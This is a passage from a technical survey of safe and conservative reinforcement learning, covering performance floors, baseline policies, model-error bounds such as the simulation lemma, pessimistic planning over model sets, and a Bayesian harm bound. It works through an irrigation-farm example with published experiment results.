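The proof for the continuing case assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state from every other state. UCRL2 only needs some policy to do so for each pair of states. CUCRL2 needs the stronger assumption because it has to put a lower bound on what its past policies earned, and a bad policy may stay in bad states for a long time. The regret bound grows with the longest average time any policy takes to get from one state to another. On the farm, the assumption relies on rain, because even a policy that never opens the valve would have to get from dry soil back to moist soil. The assumption also rules out environments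 where the agent can make it impossible to return to some states, for example by killing the crop. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

They tested their algorithms on three small simulated problems:

- In a stock-ordering problem with room for six items, the best policy's gain was 0.603 and the baseline's 0.565. CUCRL2 met the requirement for every α they tried, in 100 runs of 70,000 steps. UCRL2 often broke it during the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.
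- In a maintenance problem with 121 states, the gains were 0.89 and 0.82, and α was only 0.001. UCRL2 was in breach 53% of the time during the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete system failures. CUCRL2 was never in breach.
- In a small grid with a pit, where each episode had 10 steps and α was 0.05, an unconstrained learner was in breach 83% of the time during the first 300 episodes.

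In these tests, CUCRL2 also re-evaluated its past policies whenever new data arrived. This raises the estimated budget, but the regret proof doesn't cover the re-evaluation.

### What the running-total promise has to cost

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much baseline use is necessary. They separate the agent's baseline episodes from the rest, which amount to a run of some ordinary learning algorithm. The baseline episodes have to make up the largest shortfall between that run and the required total. The problem thus reduces to how fast an ordinary learner's regret grows, which theorists have already studied.

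Assume that the regret is at most C√t after t episodes, for some constant C. Let Δ be the difference in value between the best policy and the baseline. The best policy then exceeds the requirement by αV(π_b) + Δ per episode, so the learner's shortfall is at most

C√t − (αV(π_b) + Δ) · t.

This expression rises at first, because √t grows quickly when t is small, and then falls. Its maximum is C² / (4(αV(π_b) + Δ)). Each baseline episode adds αV(π_b) to the budget, so the agent needs

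C² / (4αV(π_b)(αV(π_b) + Δ))

baseline episodes, after which it can run the ordinary learner without any restriction.

On the farm, αV(π_b) is 0.6 and Δ is 2. If C is 30, the shortfall peaks at about 87 points after 33 episodes, and 145 controller episodes are enough to cover it. BudgetFirst would build up enough points to cover the learner's whole regret, which over 10,000 episodes is 3,000 points, or 5,000 controller episodes. Far fewer are needed here because a learner that has found good policies scores above the requirement and so makes up its early losses.

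Real problems can have a much larger C. For one standard algorithm, C is about √(H³SA), where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With 10 steps, 50 soil and weather states and 5 valve settings, C is about 500, and the agent would need about 40,000 controller episodes. That figure is for the worst environment of that size, and a real field is probably much easier to learn.

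The agent also has to know Δ, and people who knew how good the best policy was would often know a lot about how to achieve it. Assuming that Δ is zero is safe, but it raises the 145 episodes to 625. Yang and colleagues' second algorithm, LCBCE, doesn't need Δ because it estimates the budget pessimistically, as Conservative UCB does. Its regret bound has the same form.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on regret. In some environments, every learner's regret grows at least as fast as ξ√t, for some constant ξ. A conservative agent there must either run the baseline many times, losing Δ each time, or go without the budget that its experiments require. Up to constant factors, its regret after T episodes is therefore at least the larger of

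ξ√T and ξ²Δ / (αV(π_b)(αV(π_b) + Δ)).

The second expression does not contain T, so keeping the promise adds a fixed loss that matters less as learning continues. This loss is zero if the baseline is already the best policy. On the farm, the factor that multiplies ξ² is 1.3 for α = 0.1, 2.9 for α = 0.05 and 16 for α = 0.01.

Yang and colleagues' algorithms match this bound, up to constant and logarithmic factors, in bandits and in problems with finitely many states. Their result also shows that Garcelon and colleagues' regret bound for fixed-length episodes could be improved, since its extra term is larger by a factor of about S × H².

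### Keeping every episode above the floor

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives the stricter per-episode guarantee, which holds for all episodes together with probability at least 1−δ. Good performance in earlier episodes can't offset exploration in a later one, so the agent has to explore within each episode's limit. It does this by mixing the baseline with an optimistic policy, which is the policy that would be best if uncertain actions turned out as well as they plausibly could.

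Their simpler algorithm, EpsMix, chooses between the two policies at random before each episode. Let L_b and L_o be the pessimistic values of the baseline and the optimistic policy, and let w be the probability of choosing the optimistic one. The mixture just meets the floor if

w · L_o + (1−w) · L_b = F, which gives w = (L_b − F) / (L_b − L_o).

On the farm, F is 5.4. If the pessimistic values are 6 for the controller and 0 for an unfamiliar policy, w is 0.6/6 = 0.1. The agent can then try the unfamiliar policy in one of every ten episodes, the same rate as when it runs the controller nine times to build up enough margin for one trial. If more data raise the unfamiliar policy's pessimistic value to 4, w rises to 0.3. Once that value is above 5.4, the agent no longer needs to mix the two policies.

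EpsMix meets its guarantee only on average over the random choice of policy. The episode's expected score is at least 5.4 before the draw, but if the draw selects the unfamiliar policy, the farm is then running a policy whose expected score could be zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge that EpsMix is less conservative in this respect than their main algorithm, StepMix.

StepMix mixes the policies within an episode. It considers running the baseline for the first few steps and the optimistic policy for the rest, and computes a pessimistic value for each possible switching point. On the farm, the figures might be:

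| Steps with the controller | Remaining steps with the optimistic policy | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5.9 |
| 9 | 1 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 3 | 5.2 |

Switching after eight steps meets the floor of 5.4, but switching after seven does not. The two plans differ only at step 8, so the agent can mix them there. If it takes the optimistic policy's action at that step with probability w, the pessimistic value of the mixture is (1−w) · 5.6 + w · 5.2, which equals 5.4 when w = 0.5. The agent therefore runs the controller for seven steps, chooses between the controller and the optimistic policy with equal probability at step 8, and follows the optimistic policy for the last two steps. Either plan has a value of at least 5.2.

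As data accumulate, the pessimistic values rise and the switching point moves towards the start of the episode, until the agent can run the optimistic policy throughout. At first, there may be too little data to show that even the controller has a value above the floor F, in which case the agent runs the controller. This is safe as long as the controller's true value is above F, and the agent doesn't need an estimate of the margin.

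The size of that margin affects regret. Li and colleagues prove that StepMix's regret over K episodes grows like √(H³SAK), the best possible rate for an unconstrained learner, plus a term that does not grow with K. When the margin is small, this extra term is about proportional to one over the margin squared, so raising the floor from 5.4 to 5.7 would roughly quadruple the term. In Bura and colleagues' bound for DOPE, a small margin instead multiplies the part of the regret that grows with K. Because the per-episode guarantee implies the running-total one, Yang and colleagues' lower bound also applies to StepMix, and StepMix comes close to it.

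Li and colleagues also cover the case where the agent has no baseline policy, only records of episodes run by an unknown safe policy. The agent first learns a cautious policy from the records and uses that as its baseline. The proof requires the number of recorded episodes to be on the order of H⁵SA divided by the square of half the margin. For a farm with 50 states, 5 valve settings and a margin of 0.6, that is nearly 280 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In the paper's simulations, which had only five states and three steps per episode, 5,000 recorded episodes were enough.

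The other simulations were just as small. With floors of 2.0 and 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 3, StepMix and EpsMix never fell below the floor in ten runs, while an unconstrained learner fell below it in its early episodes. The higher floor delayed learning. In a separate comparison, DOPE moved away from the baseline sooner than StepMix and EpsMix but had much higher regret because it explored less efficiently. OptPess-LP never moved away from the baseline.

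### A limit on harm within each episode

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, focus on medicine, where an episode may be one patient's treatment. They object that a running total lets an algorithm concentrate its experiments on a few patients. They also object to a fixed baseline, because if the data now show that a treatment works well, the next patient should get that treatment or something almost as good, even if the original baseline was worse. Their baseline is therefore a policy that the algorithm relearns after every episode, using cautious estimates from all the data so far.

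At each step, the method compares what the current baseline would earn from the present state with what it would earn if the agent's chosen action came first. Any loss adds to the patient's deficit, and gains do not reduce it. The deficit must not exceed a budget η at any point in the episode. This is stricter than comparing totals for the episode, because good results late in the treatment cannot make up for a harmful start.

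The algorithm explores until its estimate of the deficit passes η/2, then switches to the baseline. With η = 0.6 on the farm, three exploratory actions that might add 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 to the deficit would bring the estimated deficit to 0.45 and trigger the switch. Xu and colleagues assume that no single action can add more than η/2 to the deficit, so the deficit stays within η. The assumption is strong in medicine, where one wrong dose can do serious harm.

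If the agent always explored at the start of an episode and then stopped, it would learn little about states that occur later. Xu and colleagues solve this by "stitching" episodes together. The algorithm records the state in which it stopped exploring. In the next episode it follows the baseline until it reaches that state again, and continues exploring from there. Several partial explorations together provide the same information as one complete exploratory episode.

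This works only if the baseline revisits the recorded state fairly soon. Xu and colleagues assume that any policy gets from any state to any other within half an episode on average. If exploration on the farm stopped at parched soil, the controller would have to let the soil become parched again within about five steps. A good controller is meant to prevent that, so the assumption fits badly where the baseline is good at avoiding bad states.

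The regret bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, as it does without the constraint. However, one part of the bound is proportional to 1/η and keeps growing, so a small budget continues to add regret over time, whereas for StepMix it adds only a fixed amount.

Xu and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of sepsis treatment, built from the intensive-care records in the MIMIC-III database. The simulation has 750 patient states and 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor doses. The only reward comes at the end, positive if the patient survives and negative if not. The algorithms started with data from 500 past episodes and then treated 50,000 simulated patients, with budgets between 0.078 and 0.119. Averaged over at least four runs, the new algorithm's regret levelled off about as quickly as the regret of an unconstrained learner and of Garcelon and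 colleagues' method for fixed-length episodes. The new algorithm kept within the budget for most but not all patients, while both alternatives exceeded it significantly more often.

In the HIV simulation, the agent chooses among four drug combinations every five days for 1,000 simulated days. Six continuous measurements describe the patient, so the exact same state may never recur. The algorithm therefore resumes exploring when it reaches a similar state, but the proof does not cover this version. Each algorithm treated 1,000 simulated patients, and the table shows the highest return it reached, in millions.

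| Method | Highest discounted return |
|---|---|
| Stitched exploration, η = 40 | 3.84 ± 0.04 |
| Stitched exploration, η = 60 | 3.72 ± 0.09 |
| Stitched exploration, η = 100 | 3.78 ± 0.03 |
| Always following the cautious policy | 3.75 ± 0.09 |
| Ordinary Q-learning with random exploration | 3.82 ± 0.04 |

The new method broke the constraint far less often than ordinary Q-learning and lost little or no return. The evidence that it beats the cautious policy is weaker, because it did so with only two of the three budgets and by margins about as large as the uncertainty. A larger budget did not consistently help.

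### Hard constraints when the objective keeps changing

CUCRL2, StepMix and the stitching algorithm all assume that average rewards stay fixed. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, October 2026) lets an adversary choose new losses in every episode. The transition probabilities stay fixed, and the safety costs vary randomly around fixed averages. On the farm, crop prices might change arbitrarily while the soil behaves as it always has. "Hard" means that, with high probability, the policy's expected cost stays within the limit in every episode.

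The agent must start with a known safe policy and an expert's upper bound on that policy's expected cost, which must be strictly below the limit. On the farm, the cost limit is 4.6 and the controller's expected cost is at most 4, so the initial margin d is 0.6. An earlier algorithm, CV-OPS, can start without a safe policy, but it violates the constraints while searching for one.

Like EpsMix, the algorithms mix whole policies. If a new policy's pessimistic cost c is above the limit, the agent runs the controller with probability (c − 4.6) / (c − 4). For a completely unknown policy with c = 10, this probability is 0.9.

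The policy the expert names may be far from the safest available. If some watering policy has a cost of only 2, its margin, D, is 2.6. With that policy as its fallback, the agent could try the unknown policy in about a third of episodes instead of a tenth. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore begins by looking for a safer fallback. It picks the policy that would have the largest margin under favourable assumptions and mixes it with the original fallback to collect data safely. The search ends once MA-OPS has a policy whose guaranteed margin is at least half the algorithm's optimistic estimate of D, and only then does the algorithm start optimising the changing objective.

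Ignoring problem size and logarithmic factors, MA-OPS has regret of order √T/D + 1/(dD) over T episodes. An algorithm that keeps the original fallback has a bound of order √T/d. On the farm, the growing part of the bound would shrink by a factor of D/d = 2.6/0.6, or about 4, and the narrow initial margin would add only a term that does not grow with T.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that always respects the constraints can improve on this dependence on T, d and D, except by logarithmic factors. To prove this for the one-off loss, they consider two environments that differ in which of two untested actions is safe. Until the agent can tell which environment it is in, its policy must be safe in both, so it can take these actions only with a probability of about d/D. If the initial margin is small, the agent therefore gathers evidence slowly and must keep relying on its original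 fallback in the meantime.

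## What does the floor guarantee when the agent plans with a learned model?

An agent with a learned model can predict a policy's value before running it, then compare the prediction with the performance floor after allowing for the model's errors. Suppose the farmer now sets the floor F at 6, the score the agronomist gives the present controller, and the model predicts that a new watering policy will score 7.0. Whether that 1-point margin is enough depends on how wrong the model might be.

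### From model error to value error

The simulation lemma uses a limit on a model's errors to bound the error in a policy's predicted value. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces it to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh. The error in the transition probabilities is the L1 distance, ε, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and real probabilities of all possible next states. If the model gives moist soil a 30% chance of drying out and the real chance is 31%, the chance of staying moist is also wrong by one percentage point, so ε = 0.02.

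Assume that the agent knows the rewards, and that ε limits the error for every action in every state. Let V(s) be what a policy really earns on average from state s to the end of the episode, and V̂(s) what the model predicts. The reward for the current step is the same in both, so it cancels out. With P and P̂ as the real and predicted probabilities of the next state s′, adding and subtracting the same term gives

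V(s) − V̂(s) = Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] · V(s′) + Σ P̂(s′) · [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

The first sum is the error from mispredicting the next state. An L1 distance of ε means that the model has shifted a probability of ε/2 from some next states to others. If m steps remain after this one, V(s′) lies between 0 and m, so the shift changes the value by at most mε/2. The second sum is a weighted average of the errors from the next step onwards, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Each step therefore adds at most mε/2 to the total. In a 10-step episode, m runs from 9 down to 0, and the error is at most

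(ε/2) · (9 + 8 + … + 1 + 0) = 22.5ε.

With ε = 0.02, that is 0.45. The predicted value is 7.0, so the true value is at least 6.55, which is above the floor. This lower bound would stay above the floor for any ε up to 0.044.

For episodes of H steps, the limit is εH(H−1)/4. It grows roughly with the square of H because a longer episode has more transitions to mispredict and more reward still to be earned after each one. With 20 steps, an ε of 0.02 allows an error of 1.9 points out of 20, about twice as large a share as before. Errors in predicted rewards only add up, so if each reward were wrong by 0.02, the total over 10 steps would be wrong by 0.2.

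### How tight the bound is

In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) calculate the largest error that can occur. If the real environment and the model run side by side, they can move to the same next state at each step with probability at least 1 − ε/2, so they are still together after t steps with probability at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ. Their rewards can differ only after they separate. Adding up the chances of separation over 10 steps gives a limit of 0.438 for ε = 0.02, slightly below the lemma's 0.45.

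The limit can't be any lower, because a faulty pump can produce an error that large. Suppose a policy earns 1 point per step while the pump works, and the model assumes that it always works. The real pump has a 1% chance of breaking after each step, and once it breaks, the policy earns nothing for the rest of the episode. The model predicts 10 points, but the real average is 9.562, a difference of 0.438.

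The lemma gives a higher figure because it lets the misplaced probability accumulate without limit, as if a broken pump could break again. The difference is small when errors are small, but with ε = 0.5 the lemma allows an error of 11.25, which is above the maximum possible value of 10, while Lobel and Parr's limit is 6.2. The difference also matters for long horizons. With a discount factor of 0.99, total reward can be at most 100, and for ε = 0.02 the lemma allows an error of 99 where Lobel and Parr allow about 50.

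A bound that is exact in the worst case can still be far too pessimistic for most problems. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the lemma for continuous states, which assumes that small changes in the state or action have limited effects. The bound held in all 525 simulated configurations, and in the worst ones the real error came within 0.1% of it. But at the median the bound was about 65 times as large as the real error. All the test environments were deterministic, so that ratio may not carry over to a farm with random weather. Still, an agent that relies on such a bound will probably reject many policies that would have met the floor comfortably.

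### Planning favours policies that the model overrates

A model can be accurate for most policies and still mislead an agent that uses it to choose one. Suppose the agent compares 1,000 watering policies that would all score 5.5, and the model's errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest prediction will be about 7.1. The agent picks that policy expecting it to exceed the floor by more than a point, but the policy scores 5.5.

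To solve this problem, the guarantee has to hold for all 1,000 policies at once. If each policy has a separate statistical guarantee with a 5% chance of failing, about 50 of the guarantees will fail, and the agent is especially likely to pick one of those policies. The simulation lemma covers all the policies together because ε limits the error in every state and for every action, so the 22.5ε bound applies to any policy the agent might choose.

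The average error over the training data is much easier to measure than the maximum error, but it gives weaker protection. Suppose the model is right except when the farm waters at night, where its error is 0.1. If night watering makes up 1% of the data, the average error is only 0.001. Under a policy that waters at night half the time, the average error is 0.05, fifty times as large. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) includes this ratio in its bound as a coverage constant. If the data contain no night watering, the constant is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

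Dann and colleagues propose training a second policy to seek out the situations where the model predicts worst, and collecting more data there. In one test, their method and an ordinary one each learned a simulator from a million steps in the original environment. A new policy was then trained entirely inside each simulator. With the ordinary simulator, the new policy failed in three of four control tasks, including balancing a pendulum. With theirs, it came close to the best possible performance in all four. The two methods differed in both how they collected data and how they fitted the model, so the test doesn't show how much each change contributed.

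Lobel and Parr point out that the loss from planning can be twice the error for a single policy. The model's estimate may be 0.45 too low for the best policy and 0.45 too high for the chosen one, leaving the agent 0.9 below the best possible score. Only the overestimate matters for the floor, so the allowance remains 0.45.

### The model set and the pessimistic value

The agent can keep a set of models and evaluate each policy in all of them, instead of subtracting the same allowance from every prediction. *ARMOR* (2022) keeps every model whose fit to the data is within a chosen tolerance of the best fit. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) starts from one estimated model and includes every model within a certain L1 distance of it. The distance can be different for each state and action, so the set can be narrow where the agent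 has plenty of data and wide where it has little.

A policy's pessimistic value is its lowest value across the models in the set. The agent runs the new policy if its pessimistic value is at least F, and otherwise runs the baseline.

The rule keeps the farm above the floor if the model set contains the true model and the expert's estimate is correct. If the agent runs the new policy π, then

real value of π ≥ lowest value of π in the set ≥ F,

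because the true model is one of those over which the agent took the minimum. If the agent runs the baseline, its real value is at least 6 because the agronomist's estimate is true. Provided the estimate is true, the guarantee therefore fails only if the data have misled the agent into excluding the true model, which happens with probability at most δ. If the agent updates the set as it learns, δ has to cover all the updates together.

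The proof doesn't restrict how the agent finds the new policy, so the agent can search for the one with the highest pessimistic value. The model may overestimate the value of many other policies, but this does no harm as long as the pessimistic values really are lower bounds. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a review of the theory, explains that pessimism therefore reduces the amount of data needed, because the data no longer have to cover every policy. If they cover one good policy well, its pessimistic value will be close to its real value, and the agent will choose that policy or one with a higher pessimistic value. *ActSafe* (2024) and Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER also use sets of plausible models to keep exploration safe in every episode.

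The amount of data needed can nevertheless be enormous. For a problem with S states and A actions, and N observations of each action in each state, Petrik and colleagues show that the true model lies in the set with probability at least 1−δ if the L1 distance is

√( (2/N) · ln(S · A · 2ˢ / δ) ).

With 50 soil and weather states, 5 valve settings and δ = 0.05, the farm would need about 216,000 observations of each combination of state and valve setting to reduce this distance to 0.02. That is 54 million steps, or 5.4 million episodes. With 1,000 observations of each combination, the distance is 0.29 and the simulation lemma would allow an error of up to 6.6 points.

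Prior knowledge can reduce these numbers. In one of their experiments, Petrik and colleagues plan when to buy and sell energy using a battery. They know how the battery charges and discharges, so the agent only has to learn how prices move between 10 levels, rather than separate transitions for 1,000 combinations of state and action. If the agent on the farm likewise knew how the soil and pump behave and only had to learn how the weather moves between 10 states, the same formula would require about 610,000 steps, which is still a lot but almost 90 times fewer than without that knowledge.

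### Comparing two policies within the same model

Without a number from the expert, the agent could still try to show that the new policy is at least as good as the baseline. Suppose the data leave two models:

| | New policy | Present controller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| Model B | 5.5 | 5 | +0.5 |

The new policy is half a point better than the controller whichever model is true, but the standard test rejects it because the test compares the new policy's lowest value, 5.5, with the controller's highest, 6.5. Comparing the two policies within each model shows the gain, much as Cheng's bound on the difference does for bandits.

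Petrik and colleagues turn this comparison into a planning method. They look for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the baseline:

maximise over policies π: the minimum over models M of [V_M(π) − V_M(π_b)].

They call this minimising robust baseline regret. The chosen policy's worst-case gain over the baseline is never negative, because the agent can always choose the baseline itself, which has a gain of zero in every model. If the true model is in the set, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline, even if nobody knows how good the baseline is.

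The method also lets the agent depart from the baseline only in states where the data show that another action is better, whereas the standard test must accept or reject a new policy as a whole.

The best policy may have to choose at random. For example, one change to the controller might gain 1 point in model A and nothing in model B, while another does the reverse. Neither change alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected gain of half a point in either model.

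*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a related advantage of comparing each policy with the baseline, for a method that learns from logged data without a model of the environment. The comparison guarantees that the learned policy is at least as good as the baseline, however strongly the method weights pessimism. Maximising a pessimistic estimate of the policy's own value guarantees this only for certain settings.

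### Using the expert's estimate to rule out models

The agent can use the agronomist's estimate to rule out models as well as to justify the fallback. The controller scores 5 in model B, so if she is right that it scores at least 6, model B must be false. That leaves model A, and the new policy's pessimistic value rises from 5.5 to 7, which is above the floor of 6.

The general procedure is to evaluate the baseline in every model and discard those in which it scores below the expert's figure. If that figure is correct and the original set contains the true model, the true model is kept. The lowest value among the remaining models is then still a valid lower bound, and it can't be lower than before because removing models never lowers the minimum.

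Filtering also gives a lower bound at least as high as adding the guaranteed gain to the estimate. In the example, adding a gain of 0.5 to the controller's lower bound of 6 gives 6.5, while filtering gives 7. In every model that remains after filtering, the new policy's value equals the controller's value plus the gain in that model, so it is at least 6 plus the smallest gain.

This procedure follows directly from the definitions, but no published algorithm appears to use an expert's estimate of a baseline's value in quite this way. Related methods filter models using other information. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) removes models that conflict with observed transitions and allows an action only if it is safe in every remaining model. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) uses a known ranking of states by value, for instance that moist soil is never worth less than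 dry soil, to shrink the model set without changing the result of pessimistic planning.

If the agronomist is wrong and model B is true, the filter removes the true model. The agent then certifies a score of 7 for a policy that really scores 5.5. More data of the same kind won't correct the certificate as long as the agent keeps applying the filter, and δ doesn't cover this failure. The farm loses nothing here, because the unfiltered rule would have run the controller, which scores only 5 if model B is true. But the data might also allow a model C, in which the controller scores 5 and the new policy 2. If model C is true, the unfiltered rule runs the controller and the farm ends up 1 point below the floor, while the filtered rule runs the new policy and the farm ends up 4 points below. The false estimate does more damage with the filter because the agent uses it both to justify the fallback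 and to rule out models in which the new policy does badly.

If no model survives the filter, either the estimate conflicts with the data or the original set of models was wrong. This can serve as a warning, but the estimate isn't confirmed just because some models survive.

### Why filtering can be hard to compute

The agent can easily filter a short list of models. For 100 models, it evaluates both policies in each and compares the results. But the sets that Petrik and colleagues use contain infinitely many models, because the transition probabilities can take any value within a range.

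Without the expert's estimate, the agent can still efficiently find a pessimistic value for such a set. It works backwards from the last step and chooses the worst possible transition probabilities for each state and action. It can make these choices one at a time because the probabilities for parched soil don't restrict those for moist soil.

If the controller must score at least 6, the choices depend on each other. A model can then predict very bad outcomes for parched soil only if its predictions elsewhere are good enough for the controller to reach 6. Making a transition worse for the new policy may also lower the controller's score, so the agent has to search for a model in which the new policy scores poorly but the controller still reaches 6.

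Minimising the gain over a baseline involves the same conflict. Petrik and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, even when the new policy is fixed and the agent only has to find the worst model for it. No known algorithm solves every large case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. An efficient method for the filtered problem would also solve theirs, at least approximately, because one could run it with many thresholds in place of 6, subtract each threshold from the resulting pessimistic value, and take the smallest difference.

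The problem becomes easy when the agent knows exactly what happens under the baseline's actions. The baseline's value is then the same in every model, so minimising the gain reduces to ordinary pessimistic planning. But the expert's estimate can't narrow the set of models in this case, since it either keeps all of them or removes all of them. The estimate rules out the most models when the farm has few records of how its own controller performs.

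Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm treats the baseline's transitions as known, as in the easy case, because most of the data usually come from running the baseline. In a simulated customer-service problem with few samples, this improved on the baseline much more than the standard test did. An agent that simply trusted its model could do significantly worse than the baseline. In the energy-trading problem, the approximation gave the best average result in most cases, though the averages come from only five runs. If data on the baseline are sparse, the approximation loses its safety guarantee.

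An agent can also use a cruder lower bound that ignores the expert's estimate. This bound is easy to compute and always valid, but it may be too low for the agent to approve the new policy. Checking only a random sample of models is unsafe, because the sample may miss the worst one.

### Errors where the baseline never goes

Even a correct estimate leaves a large part of the model unchecked. The present controller never waters at night, so its score carries no information about night watering. Suppose the data allow two further models, which agree about everything the controller does:

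| | Present controller | Policy that waters at night |
|---|---|---|
| Model D: night watering reduces evaporation | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Model E: night watering spreads fungus | 6.5 | 3 |

Both models pass the filter, and they would pass even if the agronomist knew that the controller scores exactly 6.5, so measuring its performance more precisely can't distinguish them. Dann and colleagues also point out that a complete record of behaviour has the same limitation, because a model that reproduces everything one policy does may still have the wrong transitions in states that this policy rarely or never visits.

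The estimate is also a single number, so errors along the baseline's usual path can cancel out. A model might predict too little rain and overestimate the benefit of opening the valve. If the two errors offset each other, the model will predict the controller's score correctly but still overestimate the score of a policy that opens the valve more often.

Pessimistic planning rejects the night-watering policy only if model E is still in the set, which lowers the policy's pessimistic value to 3. A method that compares policies within each model would also reject it then, since its guaranteed gain is −3.5. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a later version of ARMOR, explains that the agent learns to copy the reference policy where the data leave the outcome open, because departing from it there usually does badly in at least one model. The agent tries to improve on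 the reference policy only where it has data.

If an engineer builds the model class without allowing for fungus, the set never contains model E. More data can't add it, because data can only remove models from the set. ARMOR and the proof of the floor rule both assume that the class includes the true model.

### Weighing models by plausibility

The model sets described so far treat a model as either possible or excluded. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead give each model, which they call a theory, a probability. Each theory starts with a prior probability, its plausibility before any data, which the data raise or lower to a posterior probability. The aim is to limit the chance that an action causes harm. People define what counts as harm, which on the farm could be a failed crop.

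Suppose the agent is considering a long dry spell with the valve shut, and has four theories about its effects:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of crop failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 9% | 30% |
| 4 | 1% | 60% |

Averaging over the theories gives a 4.4% chance of failure. That is a reasonable forecast, but it isn't an upper bound, because theory 3 or 4 may be true. The method instead takes the highest prediction among the theories that remain plausible. It goes through them from the most to the least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a certain fraction of the total so far, including its own. With a cut-off of 0.05, theory 3 stays because 9% is about a tenth of 99%, and theory 4 drops out because 1% is a hundredth of 100%. The bound on the chance of failure is then 30%.

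Bengio and colleagues prove that this bound holds at all times and for all actions, with probability at least 1−δ, if the cut-off is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory. The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability doesn't increase on average as data arrive. The chance that this inverse ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, the true theory always keeps at least δ times its prior probability, which is above the cut-off.

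If the true theory had a prior probability of 10% and δ is 0.05, the cut-off has to be below 0.005. Theory 4 then stays in the set, and the bound rises to 60%. Nobody knows which theory is true, so choosing a valid cut-off requires a lower limit on the prior probability the agent gave the true theory. If that probability was zero, as with the missing fungus model, no cut-off is low enough.

The same set can serve as the model set in the floor rule, because it contains the true theory with probability at least 1−δ. The agent just looks for the lowest value instead of the highest chance of harm. The agent can also treat the agronomist's statement as evidence that may be wrong. Suppose models A and B are equally plausible at first, and her statement, "at least 6", is true under A and false under B. If she would say it with a probability of 95% when it is true and 5% when it is false, hearing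 it raises the probability of model A to 95% and lowers that of model B to 5%. With δ = 0.05, the cut-off has to be below 0.025, so model B stays in the set and the certificate remains at 5.5. Her statement alone isn't enough to certify 7 at this level of confidence, but further evidence could be.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a bandit problem with 10 arms and 1,024 theories about their rewards. An arm "explodes" and ends the episode if its reward exceeds a threshold, so an agent that seeks high rewards tends to cause explosions. A guardrail blocked every action whose estimated chance of explosion was too high. They ran each version for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps.

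With a cut-off close to zero, the guardrail prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action, so the agent earned little reward. With a cut-off close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate settings, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average prediction. Each theory starts with a probability of 1/1,024, so the guarantee with δ = 0.05 would require a very strict cut-off, below 0.00005. The bound held considerably more often than the proof guarantees, even with larger cut-offs. But with those larger cut-offs, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of exploding, which are the most important to block.

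Finding the most pessimistic plausible theory for a large problem is also difficult. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the posterior probabilities, and list the effect of the networks' errors as an open problem. An agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the networks underestimate, much as a planner finds policies whose value a learned model overestimates.

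### Pessimistic training in a simulator

Robot developers usually have a simulator but seldom have a complete model set. To allow for the simulator's errors, they often vary friction, mass and other properties during training, which is called domain randomization. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a policy can keep its average cost below a safety limit across these simulated worlds and still exceed the limit on the real robot.

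Their correction starts from a relative of the simulation lemma:

real cost ≤ average cost in simulation + penalty for the gap between simulation and reality.

The penalty adds up the gaps along the path the policy takes in simulation, so a policy can reduce it by avoiding situations that the simulator models poorly. The agent can't measure these gaps because it has no access to the real robot during training, so SPiDR uses disagreement between several versions of the simulator instead. At each step it predicts the next state with each version and adds a multiple of the predictions' variance to the cost. It then trains the policy to keep the increased cost below the original limit.

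As and colleagues prove that the resulting policy respects the limit in reality if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the gap between simulation and reality. The weak point of the guarantee is that this condition may not hold. If all versions of the simulator omit the same physical effect, their predictions will agree and the penalty will be small where they are all wrong. The developer also has to choose the multiplier without knowing the gap.

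SPiDR kept the average cost within the limit on two physical robots, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then ran each one five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. Ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality. SPiDR's caution reduced performance only slightly on the Go1 and improved it on the car, because the faster policies often overshot the target. RAMU, another method designed to withstand model errors, followed its commands on the Go1 in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. As and colleagues had left RAMU at its default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the difference.

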